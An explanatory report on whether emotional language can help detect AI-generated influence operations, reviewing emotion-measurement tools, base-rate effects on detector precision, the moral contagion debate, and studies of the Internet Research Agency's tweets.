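# Emotional language as a signal for detecting AI-generated influence operations

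## Influence operations, emotional language and how a detector is scored

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its operators may pose as local voters, build a website that looks like a regional newspaper, or control several hundred accounts that agree with one another. Concealment separates an operation from ordinary campaigning, so a party that publishes a false and angry advertisement under its own name is not running an influence operation. Operators often use language that expresses anger, fear and moral condemnation, and they can now have language models do the writing. Software can measure emotion in text cheaply, so platforms and researchers have reason to ask whether emotional language helps detect these operations.

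Influence operations predate language models. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating such campaigns, describes two earlier tools, automated accounts that repeated slogans and handled conversation badly, and troll farms, where paid staff post under false identities. Staff could hold a conversation, but they had to spend time on every post. Language models removed most of that work. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models play eight political personas in 180 Reddit discussions, producing 11,520 replies, and then used a copy of one of the four to grade how well each reply kept to its persona. The whole process ran on ordinary computers without human raters. The persona description shaped the replies more than the choice of model did, and replies became more extreme when a persona had to answer a counter-argument.

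Models also translate, write variants of a message and try different emotional framings of it, as *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes in a discussion of African politics. They help less in languages with little training data, where they make factual and cultural errors that can expose a false persona.

### Emotion in the text, in the reader and as a technique

"Emotional" can describe a text's wording, its reader's state or its writer's purpose. "I am terrified of flying" expresses fear but is unlikely to frighten the reader. A text can also cause fear without expressing it. For example, "The guard at the reservoir goes home at six" could alarm a town whose residents were already worried about an attack on their water supply.

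Even the emotion a post expresses depends partly on who judges it. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 illustrated social media posts from their writers, who said which emotion each post expressed. Readers then tried to identify that emotion for 1,440 of the posts. They scored 0.47 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels. They matched one another better, at 0.57, so readers to some extent share an interpretation that the writer does not. Most emotion software learns from readers' labels.

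An emotional appeal is an attempt to move an audience by arousing a feeling such as fear, anger or hope. In *From Emotion to Expression*, Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between an utterance's literal content, the intention behind it and its effect on whoever hears it. They classify an appeal to fear under intention; the effect is the hardest of the three to observe. They also note that campaigns against smoking and drink-driving openly rely on fear, and that communication researchers do not consider such appeals manipulative if the campaign uses them with care and tells people what they can do. An emotional appeal is therefore weak evidence about whether its author is honest.

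### Measuring expressed emotion

The simplest method counts words. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that psychologists have used since the 1990s, reports the percentage of words in a text that match its dictionaries. LIWC's *How It Works* page gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words, which scores 5.0%. The other common list is the NRC Emotion Lexicon. Mohammad and Turney built it by asking online workers which of eight emotions they associated with a word (*Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, 2013). They chose "associated with" because workers agreed less when asked what a word *evokes*. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* lists the current size as 14,182 words, each marked as either associated or not associated with each emotion.

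A human reader would find no anger, joy or sadness in the sentence "The stone path leads to the beach, and the sky is cloudy." Among the NRC entries that *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reproduces, *beach* counts as joy and *cloudy* as sadness. *Stone* counted as anger until researchers corrected the list, according to the entry for the revised version, *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, in ISLRN, a registry of language resources. With those three entries alone, the twelve-word sentence scores 8.3% for each emotion.

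Short texts are part of the trouble, since a single stray match in twelve words moves the score by eight points. LIWC's guidance advises scepticism about any text under 25 to 50 words, which includes many social media posts. LIWC can also miss context. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) notes that it finds positive emotion in "This is not good". In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, Öhman and Mohammad (2026) showed people words alone and then in sentences. The sentence changed their judgement of the word as positive or negative in 56.8% of cases, against 19.9% for control words. The researchers had picked words likely to shift, so the 56.8% figure does not describe vocabulary in general.

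Word lists also miss emotion expressed without the words they contain. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) contains passages that convey a particular emotion without naming it, and the NRC list matched slightly fewer emotion words in them (6.0% of words) than in neutral passages (7.1%). Something similar happens with real forum posts. *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, by Hunter and Grant, reports a hand check of LIWC on 2,771 words from a white nationalist forum. The program tagged ten words as anger, all correctly, but missed fourteen others. The sample is tiny and comes from eight users, but Hunter and Grant chose it to see whether LIWC could fail on such material, and the missed words show that it can.

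The defence of LIWC, that errors average out in long texts, holds for accidental errors like *stone* but not for systematic ones. If the word list lacks a community's angry vocabulary, it will miss those words however long the text is. A comparison between two groups of accounts is valid only if the list misses about as much in one group as in the other.

Trained classifiers take whole sentences as input. Developers train them to reproduce the emotion labels that people have given to a set of texts, so the results depend on whose texts and labels they used. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, ran two fear classifiers over the same 2,765 texts. The one trained on BRIGHTER, a collection of social media posts, labelled 70.8% of them fearful, while the one trained on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, labelled 7.6% fearful. But the two ranked the texts in nearly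 the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.897, where 1 means identical order. So a claim that most of an operation's posts are fearful means little unless the same classifier has also scored the posts around them. For surprise, even that comparison was unreliable, because classifiers trained on different collections gave conflicting results on which of two sets of tweets contained more of it.

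The choice of comparison group can also distort the result. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word lists, trained classifiers and language models on over a million posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. All three kinds of tool made more errors on men's posts. In 48% of the pairings of model and mood, that gap alone could make women appear more than 10% more emotional than men who felt the same. A researcher who compared an operation with a mostly male forum could therefore find more emotion in the operation only because the classifier missed some of the men's. Some projects run several classifiers and look at where they disagree, as *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) did with three.

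The third method is to ask a language model which emotions a text expresses. The prompt in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) lists 27 emotions and "neutral" and instructs the model to return only those that apply. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, found that simple prompts of this kind matched human annotators well in 12 languages with no extra training, which suits operations that post in several languages. However, human annotators agree on some emotions much more than others. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that agreement among the GoEmotions annotators was 0.749 for gratitude and 0.144 for nervousness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such low agreement makes it hard to show that a model detects nervousness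 accurately, because the annotators' labels define the right answer.

### Manipulative, machine-written or covert

An emotion score describes a text, but people who build detectors want to know whether the text is manipulative, whether a machine wrote it, or whether a covert operation is behind it. Research on one of these questions rarely answers another. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Propaganda Forensics* that researchers who study persuasion infer intent from the text, and those who study machine authorship infer from statistical traces that a machine wrote it, but neither group can see what the operator asked the model to write. They tested separately for persuasion techniques and machine authorship, using articles from a network that the French agency VIGINUM and the threat analysts Insikt Group had already exposed, so they knew beforehand that an operation was behind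 the articles.

Some invented cases show how the answers come apart.

| Text | Manipulative? | Machine-written? | Covert operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health ministry's signed anti-smoking advert, frightening and drafted by a chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| A candidate's own speech about a "flood" of refugees | Yes | No | No |
| Recipes that a troll-farm employee posts to make a false account look real | No | No | Yes |
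| A patient's furious complaint about a closed clinic, translated by a language model | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot's scare story about migrants on a counterfeit local news site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clinic complaint comes from an ordinary patient, but it is angry and a machine produced its wording, so a detector that combined an emotion score with a test for AI text would wrongly flag it as part of an influence operation. Neither test would flag the recipes.

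### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Suppose that a detector sorts accounts into suspicious and unsuspicious. Its *recall* is the share of real operation accounts that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. The *base rate*, written *p*, is the share of all accounts that really belong to an operation. What an investigator with a list of flagged accounts wants is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation:

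PPV = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the fraction of all accounts that are correctly flagged, and the denominator adds the fraction that are wrongly flagged. The same formula applies to single texts.

On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.5% belong to an operation, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would catch 4,000 of the 5,000 operation accounts. It would also flag 49,750 of the 995,000 legitimate accounts. Of the 53,750 flagged accounts, only 4,000 would belong to the operation, a PPV of about 7.4%.

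Computer security researchers encountered this base-rate problem earlier. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detector needs a very low false-positive rate as well as high recall. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that the field still has no clear idea how low that rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector for malicious commands produced far more false alarms than expected, and attributes the excess to the base rate.

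Odds show the signal's effect more clearly. Before any test, the odds that a given account belongs to the operation are 5,000 to 995,000, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% / 5% = 16. The new odds are 16 to 199, which is again a probability of about 7.4%. For a flag to be right half the time, the multiplier would have to be 199, which at 80% recall requires a false-positive rate of about 0.4%.

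A weak signal barely changes the odds. If an emotion score flagged 30% of operation accounts and 20% of legitimate ones, its multiplier would be 1.5, and a flag would raise an account's chance of belonging to the operation from 0.5% to 0.75%. Two signals with multipliers of 16 each combine to give 256, enough for a PPV of 56%, provided that they do not make their mistakes on the same accounts. Emotion could therefore be useful in a detector alongside other signals, even if it is poor evidence alone.

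The multiplier also explains why laboratory results can look so much better than this. The same detector has a PPV of 94% on a test set in which half the accounts belong to an operation. On a live platform, nobody knows *p*. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) found that Botometer, a popular tool for scoring how bot-like an account is, calculates one score on the assumption that about 50% of accounts are bots and another on the assumption that 15% are. Researchers who used the tool to estimate how common bots are therefore got results that depended partly on the assumed share.

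### What an emotion signal depends on

Emotional language raises the odds that an account belongs to an influence operation only if operation accounts are more emotional than the legitimate accounts around them. For AI-written operations, this depends on several claims. The first is that emotional language helps messages spread, since operators otherwise gain little by using it. Psychologists have reported this effect, called moral contagion, for words that carry both a moral judgement and a feeling, but others dispute it. The second is that operations use more of this language than the accounts around them, which are often in political arguments where people are already angry. The third is that the emotion remains when a language model takes over the writing.

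To be a useful signal, emotional language must also be hard for operators to drop. In Olejnik's experiment, tone was one field in a persona template, alongside ideology and stance, so an operator could turn "sarcastic" into "analytical" by changing a word. Any drawback for the operator would be that calmer posts reach fewer people.

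## Whether moral-emotional language drives sharing

The case for moral contagion began in 2017, when psychologists reported that people shared political messages more if the messages contained more moral-emotional words, such as "hate" and "evil". Researchers have since disputed whether the words cause the sharing or merely occur in messages that people would have shared anyway.

### Counting retweets per word

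Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They compared an existing list of moral words with an existing list of emotional words, and classed the 159 words on both lists, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. Another 329 words, such as "duty", were only on the moral list, and 819, such as "fear", were only on the emotional list. To check the moral-emotional category, they showed 50 people unlabelled sets of words and asked which set best combined morality with emotion, and 76% chose the moral-emotional set.

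For each topic they then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts how often people retweet a message from the words in it:

ln(expected retweets) = b₀ + b₁ × (moral-emotional words) + b₂ × (purely moral words) + b₃ × (purely emotional words) + controls

The controls were the tweet author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the author, and whether the tweet contained a link or media. About 70% of the gun control tweets got no retweets, while a few tweets in any such collection get thousands. The researchers therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts whose variance is much larger than their mean.

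Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, each extra moral-emotional word multiplies the expected number of retweets by e raised to the power b₁, called the incidence rate ratio (IRR). If b₁ is 0.18, the IRR is about 1.20, so a tweet with 10 expected retweets would have 12 with one more moral-emotional word and 14.4 with two. An IRR of 1 means no difference, and anything below 1 means fewer retweets. The ratio compares tweets that differ by one moral-emotional word and match on every other item in the equation, but they can still differ in ways the equation leaves out.

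The incidence rate ratio for moral-emotional words was 1.19 for gun control, 1.17 for same-sex marriage and 1.24 for climate change. The average is 1.20, or the 20% increase in sharing per word that later work usually cites. Purely moral words made almost no difference (0.98, 0.99 and 1.04). Purely emotional words increased sharing for same-sex marriage (1.15) and climate change (1.08) but had no effect for gun control.

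Both outrage and positive moral language were linked to sharing, depending on the topic. In the tweets on same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words had an IRR of 1.92 and negative ones an IRR of 0.87, meaning that condemnation went with fewer retweets. The researchers point out that most people tweeting about the subject at the time were celebrating. On climate change, negative words had an IRR of 1.31 and positive ones had no clear effect. Anger also went with fewer retweets on same-sex marriage and more on climate change, while sadness went with fewer retweets throughout.

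For gun control and climate change, the extra sharing also came more from the author's own political side. Brady and colleagues estimated each user's ideology from the accounts that user followed, then counted retweets from the same side and the opposing side separately. The association with moral-emotional words was 34% stronger within the author's side for climate change and 20% stronger for gun control, though the gun control difference was only just distinguishable from zero. They found no reliable difference for same-sex marriage.

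### Six more sets of tweets, and the letters X, Y and Z

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) first re-ran the regressions on the original data and got the same incidence rate ratios (IRRs). When they left out the controls, the IRR for gun control rose from 1.19 to 1.36, while those for climate change and same-sex marriage fell to 1.15 and 1.08, the last no longer statistically significant. All three estimates stayed above 1, but their size depended on whether the controls were included. The 2017 paper had described its estimates as almost the same with and without controls.

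They then applied the method to six other sets of tweets on political subjects. The table gives the IRR for each additional moral-emotional word, with its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data). These figures come from the analysis without controls such as the tweet author's follower count, because four of the sets came from public archives that lacked some of that information. The last column is from a second test, described below.

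| Subject of the tweets | Tweets | IRR per moral-emotional word | IRR per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15 (1.11–1.18) | 1.08 |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91 (0.88–0.95) | 1.13 |
| #MuellerReport | 39,068 | 1.28 (1.16–1.42) | 1.12 |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) | 1.01 |
| Brexit referendum result | 5,660 | 0.89 (0.72–1.13) | 1.00 |
| #WomensMarch | 3,778 | 1.01 (0.77–1.38) | 0.89 |

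Only two of the six datasets show moral contagion. Burton and colleagues had all the controls for two of the datasets. Adding them left the #MuellerReport figure at 1.27 but reduced the COVID-19 figure to 1.01, which is no effect.

The four failures do not count equally against the theory. The Brexit and #WomensMarch sets are small, and their intervals are wide enough to include both a 12% gain and a loss. The election set contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it is poorly suited to showing what makes a tweet go viral. The #MeToo result is stronger evidence against the theory. That set has 151,035 tweets and an interval entirely below 1, which means people shared tweets less when they contained more moral-emotional words. The COVID-19 result is also a problem for the theory, because the effect disappeared when ordinary controls were added.

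Burton and colleagues also tested a deliberately absurd theory that the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet predicts sharing. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six sets. They then compared equations using the Akaike information criterion, a score of how well an equation fits the data with a penalty for each extra term. The letter count scored better than moral-emotional words alone in five of the six sets, and better than the full equation with all three word counts in two. In one of those five sets, the #WomensMarch tweets, more X's, Y's and Z's went with less sharing.

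The number of Y's in a tweet could be associated with retweets because it stands in for length or a personal tone. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, and "you", "my" and "why" all contain a Y. In a set of 150,000 tweets, even a weak association of this kind is statistically significant. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the letter counts were still positively associated with retweets overall in analyses that included character count among the possible controls.

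Something else could likewise explain why tweets with moral-emotional words are retweeted more. Committed partisans use more of these words and also have committed followers, who may retweet their posts whatever the wording. A mass shooting makes people both write more condemning tweets and retweet more. The regression controls for follower counts and verification but not for how partisan the followers are or what happened that day. Burton and colleagues note that epidemiologists had the same problem when standard regressions on a large health survey suggested that acne, headaches and height were contagious.

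More careful analysis helps only to a limited extent, because researchers have no clear guide to the right choices for social media data. In a laboratory, a researcher can discard a reaction time ten times the average because it means the participant was not paying attention. A tweet with 100,000 retweets is not an error, yet a few such tweets can decide the result. Burton and colleagues therefore ran every defensible version of the analysis on their three largest datasets, with different controls and with the 10, 100 or 1,000 most shared tweets removed. The median result for moral-emotional words corresponds to an IRR of about 1.20 for COVID-19, 1.11 for #MuellerReport and 0.98 for #MeToo. For the letters, it was between 1.04 and 1.07 in all three datasets, so the results for the absurd theory were, if anything, more stable than those for moral-emotional words.

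They objected to inferring a cause from a large collection of tweets alone. They did not conclude that moral contagion is false, and they noted that laboratory work seemed to support it.

### The replication and what it settles

In April 2021, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) described a reply by Brady, Van Bavel and others, a preprint that repeated the 2017 study on five newer American controversies, including Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the killing of George Floyd and the dispute over masks. The journal version, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), was a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers publicly committed to their analysis plan beforehand. It covered 849,266 messages and found an IRR of 1.15.

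They also ran a meta-analysis of all the data they could find on the question, 27 studies from five laboratories with 4,821,006 messages. The abstract on the website of Brady's university gives the pooled IRR as 1.12, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.19. A replication atlas entry, FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, quotes the abstract with 1.13 and an interval from 1.06 to 1.20. The lower figure may come from an earlier draft, since the 2021 preprint also gave 12%. On either figure, the original 20% was an overestimate, and an operator who removed one moral-emotional word from each post would lose roughly a tenth of the expected shares.

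The replication makes it very unlikely that the 2017 result was a fluke of the three topics studied. The effect also appeared when the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model, judge the moral-emotional content, which answers a complaint about word lists.

The 849,266 new messages are a good reply to Burton and colleagues if their objection was that the association fails to appear in new data. But the letter count, an absurd explanation for sharing, also carried over to four of six new datasets. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying twenty versions of an analysis and publishing the one that worked, but it does nothing about a hidden common cause, as Burton and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Pooling does not help either if the studies share the problem, and according to Hendrix all 27 used the same methods.

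The effect also varies a good deal between topics. The interval from 1.06 to 1.19 describes how precisely the researchers know the average, so the effect for a new topic could fall outside it, as it did for #MeToo.

The preprint already listed 27 studies from five laboratories, as the journal version does. The pooled messages therefore probably date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were widely used, and people wrote most of them.

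### A larger effect when a model does the measuring

Burton and colleagues had also questioned the word lists, which predicted human judgements of moral expression well in one collection of #MeToo tweets but hardly better than chance in a collection of hate speech. If the lists are that unreliable, they could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one.

Cheng, Rice and colleagues, a group based mainly at Oxford, examined this possibility in a November 2025 research note, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*. They first compared several tools with human labels of whether a tweet was moral. A model trained for the task agreed best, with an F1 of 0.76, followed by GPT-4.1-nano, a small general language model, at 0.71. The word lists scored modestly lower, at 0.68 and 0.69. They then used language-model measurements to re-run the regressions on all nine sets of tweets,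 the three from 2017 and the six from 2021.

The association was significant in seven of the nine sets, and most of the effects were far larger than before. The IRR was 3.73 for gun control, 3.35 for COVID-19 and 1.92 for #MeToo, which had been the strongest evidence against the theory. The association was not significant for #WomensMarch (1.03) or same-sex marriage (0.97).

These results are preliminary, because the note is an extended abstract of the first part of an unfinished project. Its IRRs are for moral content, with emotional and moral-emotional content as controls, whereas the original theory concerns moral-emotional language. The earlier results that Cheng and colleagues print for comparison also mix two variables. The figures for #MeToo, COVID-19 and #MuellerReport are the 2021 IRRs for moral-emotional words, while those for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change are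 the 2017 IRRs for purely moral words. The gun control comparison, 0.98 with 3.73, is therefore between moral words and moral content, but the earlier figure in the COVID-19 comparison, 1.15 with 3.35, is for moral-emotional words.

The unit matters as well. An IRR of 1.15 per word compares tweets that differ by one moral-emotional word. If the language model instead labeled each tweet as moral or non-moral, its IRR would compare those two groups, which is a much bigger difference. The note does not specify which unit it used, although the comparison with human labels treated GPT as a yes/no classifier. At 15% per word, a tweet would need between eight and nine such words to reach 3.35, more than most tweets have room for. So the choice of unit could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

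Measuring moral language more accurately does not remove the hidden common cause. A tweet that a model classifies as moral is likely to be a complete statement of opinion, while one classified as non-moral may be a bare link or a fragment, which few people would share anyway. Cheng and colleagues plan a study using double machine learning, a technique that estimates a causal effect after algorithms have modelled the influence of many other variables. The same caution applies to *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), which introduced a new detector of moral language and found a strong association between moral alignment and endorsement in COVID-19 tweets.

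### Experiments on the intention to share

Experiments can test whether wording affects sharing because the researcher decides who sees which wording. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants. Adding moral-emotional expressions to a political message made people more willing to share it. People who identified strongly with their party, or held more extreme views, were more inclined to share such messages. Briefly reminding participants of their political identity had mixed results.

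These experiments are the best evidence that the wording itself has an effect, but they measure what people say they would share when a study shows them the message. On a real platform, people would first have to come across the message, which depends on a recommendation algorithm and the accounts they follow. The experiments therefore support the direction of the 12% estimate but cannot confirm its size.

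Other experiments suggest that much of the effect depends on the reader's attitude to the issue. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* describes twelve online experiments in which 6,989 people saw true and false partisan news on subjects such as abortion and immigration. Participants preferred to share news that favoured their own side, and the preference was stronger on issues that had absolute moral importance to them. An operator could exploit this with a calmly worded story on such an issue, and a detector that counted emotional words would find few in it.

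The moral vocabulary also has to suit the audience, because strongly moral wording can reduce sharing even among people who agree with the conclusion. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* describes an experiment in which participants read a message either for or against abortion rights. Liberals were less willing to share the supportive message when it appealed to the sanctity of the family, social order and spiritual purity than when it appealed to autonomy and harm.

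### Video platforms and other exceptions

Most of this evidence comes from Twitter, and the other large platforms work differently. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020) attribute the spread of moralised content to users' motivation, the content's hold on their attention and the platform's design. If they are right about design, the effect should vary between platforms.

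*Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2026) examines 2,027,595 TikTok videos and 1,126,972 Instagram posts from the 2024 US presidential campaign, using hashtags to identify posts on the economy, immigration and both sides of the abortion debate. On TikTok, the economy was the most common of these subjects, with 37,700 videos compared with 6,513 opposing abortion, but anti-abortion and immigration videos had the highest peaks in views per video. On Instagram, the economy led in both posts and views, and posts opposing abortion had the fewest views. Yuan and Chang attribute the difference between the platforms to their recommendation systems, since TikTok recommends videos from accounts that a user does not follow, while Instagram favours established accounts.

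The study measures views, not shares, and compares subjects more than wording. It did score captions for moral language, and found it even in posts about the economy, especially those about cryptocurrency, which appealed to loyalty and opposed government authority. Moral language was common on both platforms, though it made up a larger share of captions on Instagram than on TikTok, and the subjects that drew the most views differed between them. The scores do not cover pictures or speech, which is a serious gap for TikTok.

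The evidence linking moral condemnation to engagement is stronger on YouTube. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) collected 397,897 videos that 7 Korean and 16 American news channels posted in 2024. They trained a model on human labels to estimate the probability that a video's title and thumbnail expressed each of several moral emotions. They related these probabilities to views, likes and comments, controlling for channel, video length, month and day of the week.

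Videos that condemned other people's conduct had more engagement of every kind in both countries. In the United States the incidence rate ratio (IRR) was 1.94 for views, 2.28 for likes and 3.04 for comments, and in Korea it was 1.04, 1.16 and 1.73. These figures are not comparable with the 1.12 per word, because they describe a move from 0 to 1 in the model's probability that a video condemns someone. Park and colleagues describe them as an upper bound. Praise was generally associated with less engagement, and American videos that praised someone drew about 30% fewer views on the same scale. Human labellers agreed less on the American videos than on the Korean ones, so the American figures are based on less reliable labels. Like the Twitter regressions, this study is observational, and a scandal may attract both outraged headlines and viewers.

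In science communication, positive language can spread faster than negative language. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* (Luo, Yang and Teo, 2022) examined 243,567 tweets that linked to early research on the virus. Tweets with positive emotion spread faster than tweets with negative emotion, especially when they linked to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. One possible reason is that people like to share what makes them look helpful or well informed. However, the study measured emotion with the LIWC word list, which counted "positive" as a positive-emotion word and "critical" as a negative one. Early in a pandemic, many tweets with those words were probably about test results and patients in intensive care.

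The link between moral-emotional language and sharing can also depend on whether the message is true. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2022) found that condemning language was associated with more retweets for false rumours but not for true ones. This may not help a detector identify influence operations, because the finding concerns how far rumours spread, and many people who pass on a false rumour believe it and don't hide who they are.

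*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, concludes that moral contagion is "conditional, not universal". Moral-emotional wording spread widely when users blamed an individual for the event. It had less effect, and sometimes backfired, when they blamed institutions or disagreed over who was at fault. Unverified accounts gained the most from emotional language, while verified and institutional accounts gained little. If that last result holds elsewhere, emotional language would help operators who pose as ordinary citizens, but it would help real ordinary citizens just as much.

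Together, the experiments and the replication make it likely that moral-emotional wording increases sharing of political messages on average, by roughly an eighth per word on Twitter. For a particular subject, platform and audience, the effect may be much larger, absent or negative.

### The step from reach to covert origin

Emotional language is not necessarily a sign of an influence operation, even if it helps messages spread and influence operations want theirs to spread, because almost everyone else who posts about politics also wants to be read. Brady and colleagues wrote in 2017 that politicians, community leaders and organisers of social movements probably express moral emotion to reach more people, and that it might well work.

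Moral-emotional language seems to help politicians spread their messages. PsyPost's *Study moral emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016* summarises an analysis of tweets from the year before the 2016 US election, 9,505 by Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, 99,750 by senators and 177,000 by members of the House of Representatives. Tweets that combined moral and emotional words tended to get more retweets. Activists have a similar incentive to use such language. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of over a million posts that linked to Change.org petitions, in which outrage brought the petitions attention but not always signatures.

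By Park and colleagues' measure, condemnation was the leading moral emotion in 25.7% of the American news videos and 35.6% of the Korean ones. Suppose that 0.5% of all videos came from influence operations and that a detector flagged every video led by condemnation. Suppose also, generously, that every video from an operation was of this kind, so the detector missed none. If the legitimate videos were like the American news videos, only about 1.9% of the flagged videos would come from an operation. If they were like the Korean ones, about 1.4% would. Condemning videos reach many people, but flagging them would hardly help an investigator, because so many come from broadcasters that identify themselves.

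The size of the contagion effect does not enter this calculation. If each moral-emotional word tripled the number of shares, operators and senators would both have a stronger reason to use such words, and the proportion of flagged videos that came from operations need not change. Learning that a troll farm's angrier tweets got more retweets than its calmer ones would not help distinguish it from Congress, whose angrier tweets also get more retweets.

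Moral-emotional language has social drawbacks for the person who uses it. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments, people saw partisans who shared such messages as less open-minded and less worthwhile for members of the other side to talk to. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* found that politicians, journalists and activists who used more moral and moral-emotional words got more hate speech in the replies. Someone behind an invented persona does not have to live with that reputation or those replies, and so might use more of this language than a sincere partisan would.

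The argument is plausible, but so is the opposite conclusion. Operators who want an account to pass as a friendly neighbour, or who need people on both sides to trust it, have reason to keep its tone mild. And many sincere partisans do not mind being disliked by their opponents, since the messages that opponents dislike make them look more loyal to their own side. Only a comparison of real operation accounts with legitimate ones can show whether operations use more emotional language.

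## Emotion in the tweets of Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to post on social media under invented identities, many of them American. In 2018 the US special counsel Robert Mueller obtained an indictment of the agency and its financier for conspiracy to defraud the United States. That October, Twitter began publishing the tweets of accounts it had linked to states. By 2021 the archive covered 23 operations and 84,262 accounts, according to *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*. It includes about nine million tweets from the agency, in 58 languages (*Mapping the Russian Internet Troll Network on Twitter using a Predictive Model*, 2024).

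People wrote these tweets, the last of them in 2018, so they show how well emotional language distinguishes an influence operation from ordinary tweeting when no language model is involved. Twitter had already identified the agency's accounts, so researchers can compare them with ordinary ones, though Twitter may have missed the agency's less active accounts.

Much of the agency's output was not political. Feehan's (2026) dissertation, *Framing Influence*, cites a hand-coded study of the agency's tweets from the month before the 2016 US election. The study classed a large share of them as "camouflage", meaning posts that made an account look authentic and attracted followers without arguing for anything. A detector based on anger would miss these posts.

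### Classifiers trained on the agency's accounts

Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Content-based features predict social media influence operations*, trained classifiers to distinguish posts by known operations from those of general and politically active American users. According to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*, the operations' data comprised 7.2 million posts by about 8,000 Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan accounts, from late 2015 to 2019. The researchers trained and tested a classifier every month for each campaign on five tasks, which Feehan says included recognising posts from a later period, from accounts absent from the training data and from another platform. Content-based features performed well across periods, countries, platforms and tasks.

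Features drawn from posts succeeded here, but emotion was not necessarily among them. GlobalSpec's examples are a post's timing, its word count, whether it links to a news site and how it relates to other information circulating at the time, none of which measures emotion.

The method's developers acknowledged its limits. Princeton SPIA (2020), the policy school that publicised the work, cautioned that someone must identify recent activity from a campaign before a classifier can learn from it. The combination of features that revealed a campaign also changed over time and between campaigns, so a feature that helped in one month might not help in the next. The study's data end in 2019, so it is now historical evidence.

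In *TexTrolls*, Ghanem, Buscaldi and Rosso (2019) compared 2,023 of the agency's accounts that posted mainly in English with 94,643 American accounts that had tweeted about the 2016 election, so about 2% of the accounts in the test were trolls. Their classifier used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, lists of moral words, expressions of doubt or denial, swear words and several other categories, and grammatical features.

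Ghanem and colleagues scored each set of features by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for regular users. A classifier that labels every account regular gets 0.99 for regular users and 0 for trolls, so its macro-F1 is about 0.50. They tested the word lists in two ways. In the first, they averaged each feature over all of an account's tweets. In the second, an algorithm sorted the tweets into seven themes, such as police shootings, Islam and war, and support for Trump, and they calculated the features separately for each theme.

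| Features used | Macro-F1, all tweets together | Macro-F1, theme by theme |
|---|---|---|
| None (call every account regular) | 0.50 | |
| Emotion words (NRC) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Positive and negative words (NRC) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Moral words | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Hedges, reporting verbs and other signs of bias | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Selected LIWC categories | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Grammar and function words | 0.91 | |
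| All features | | 0.94 |

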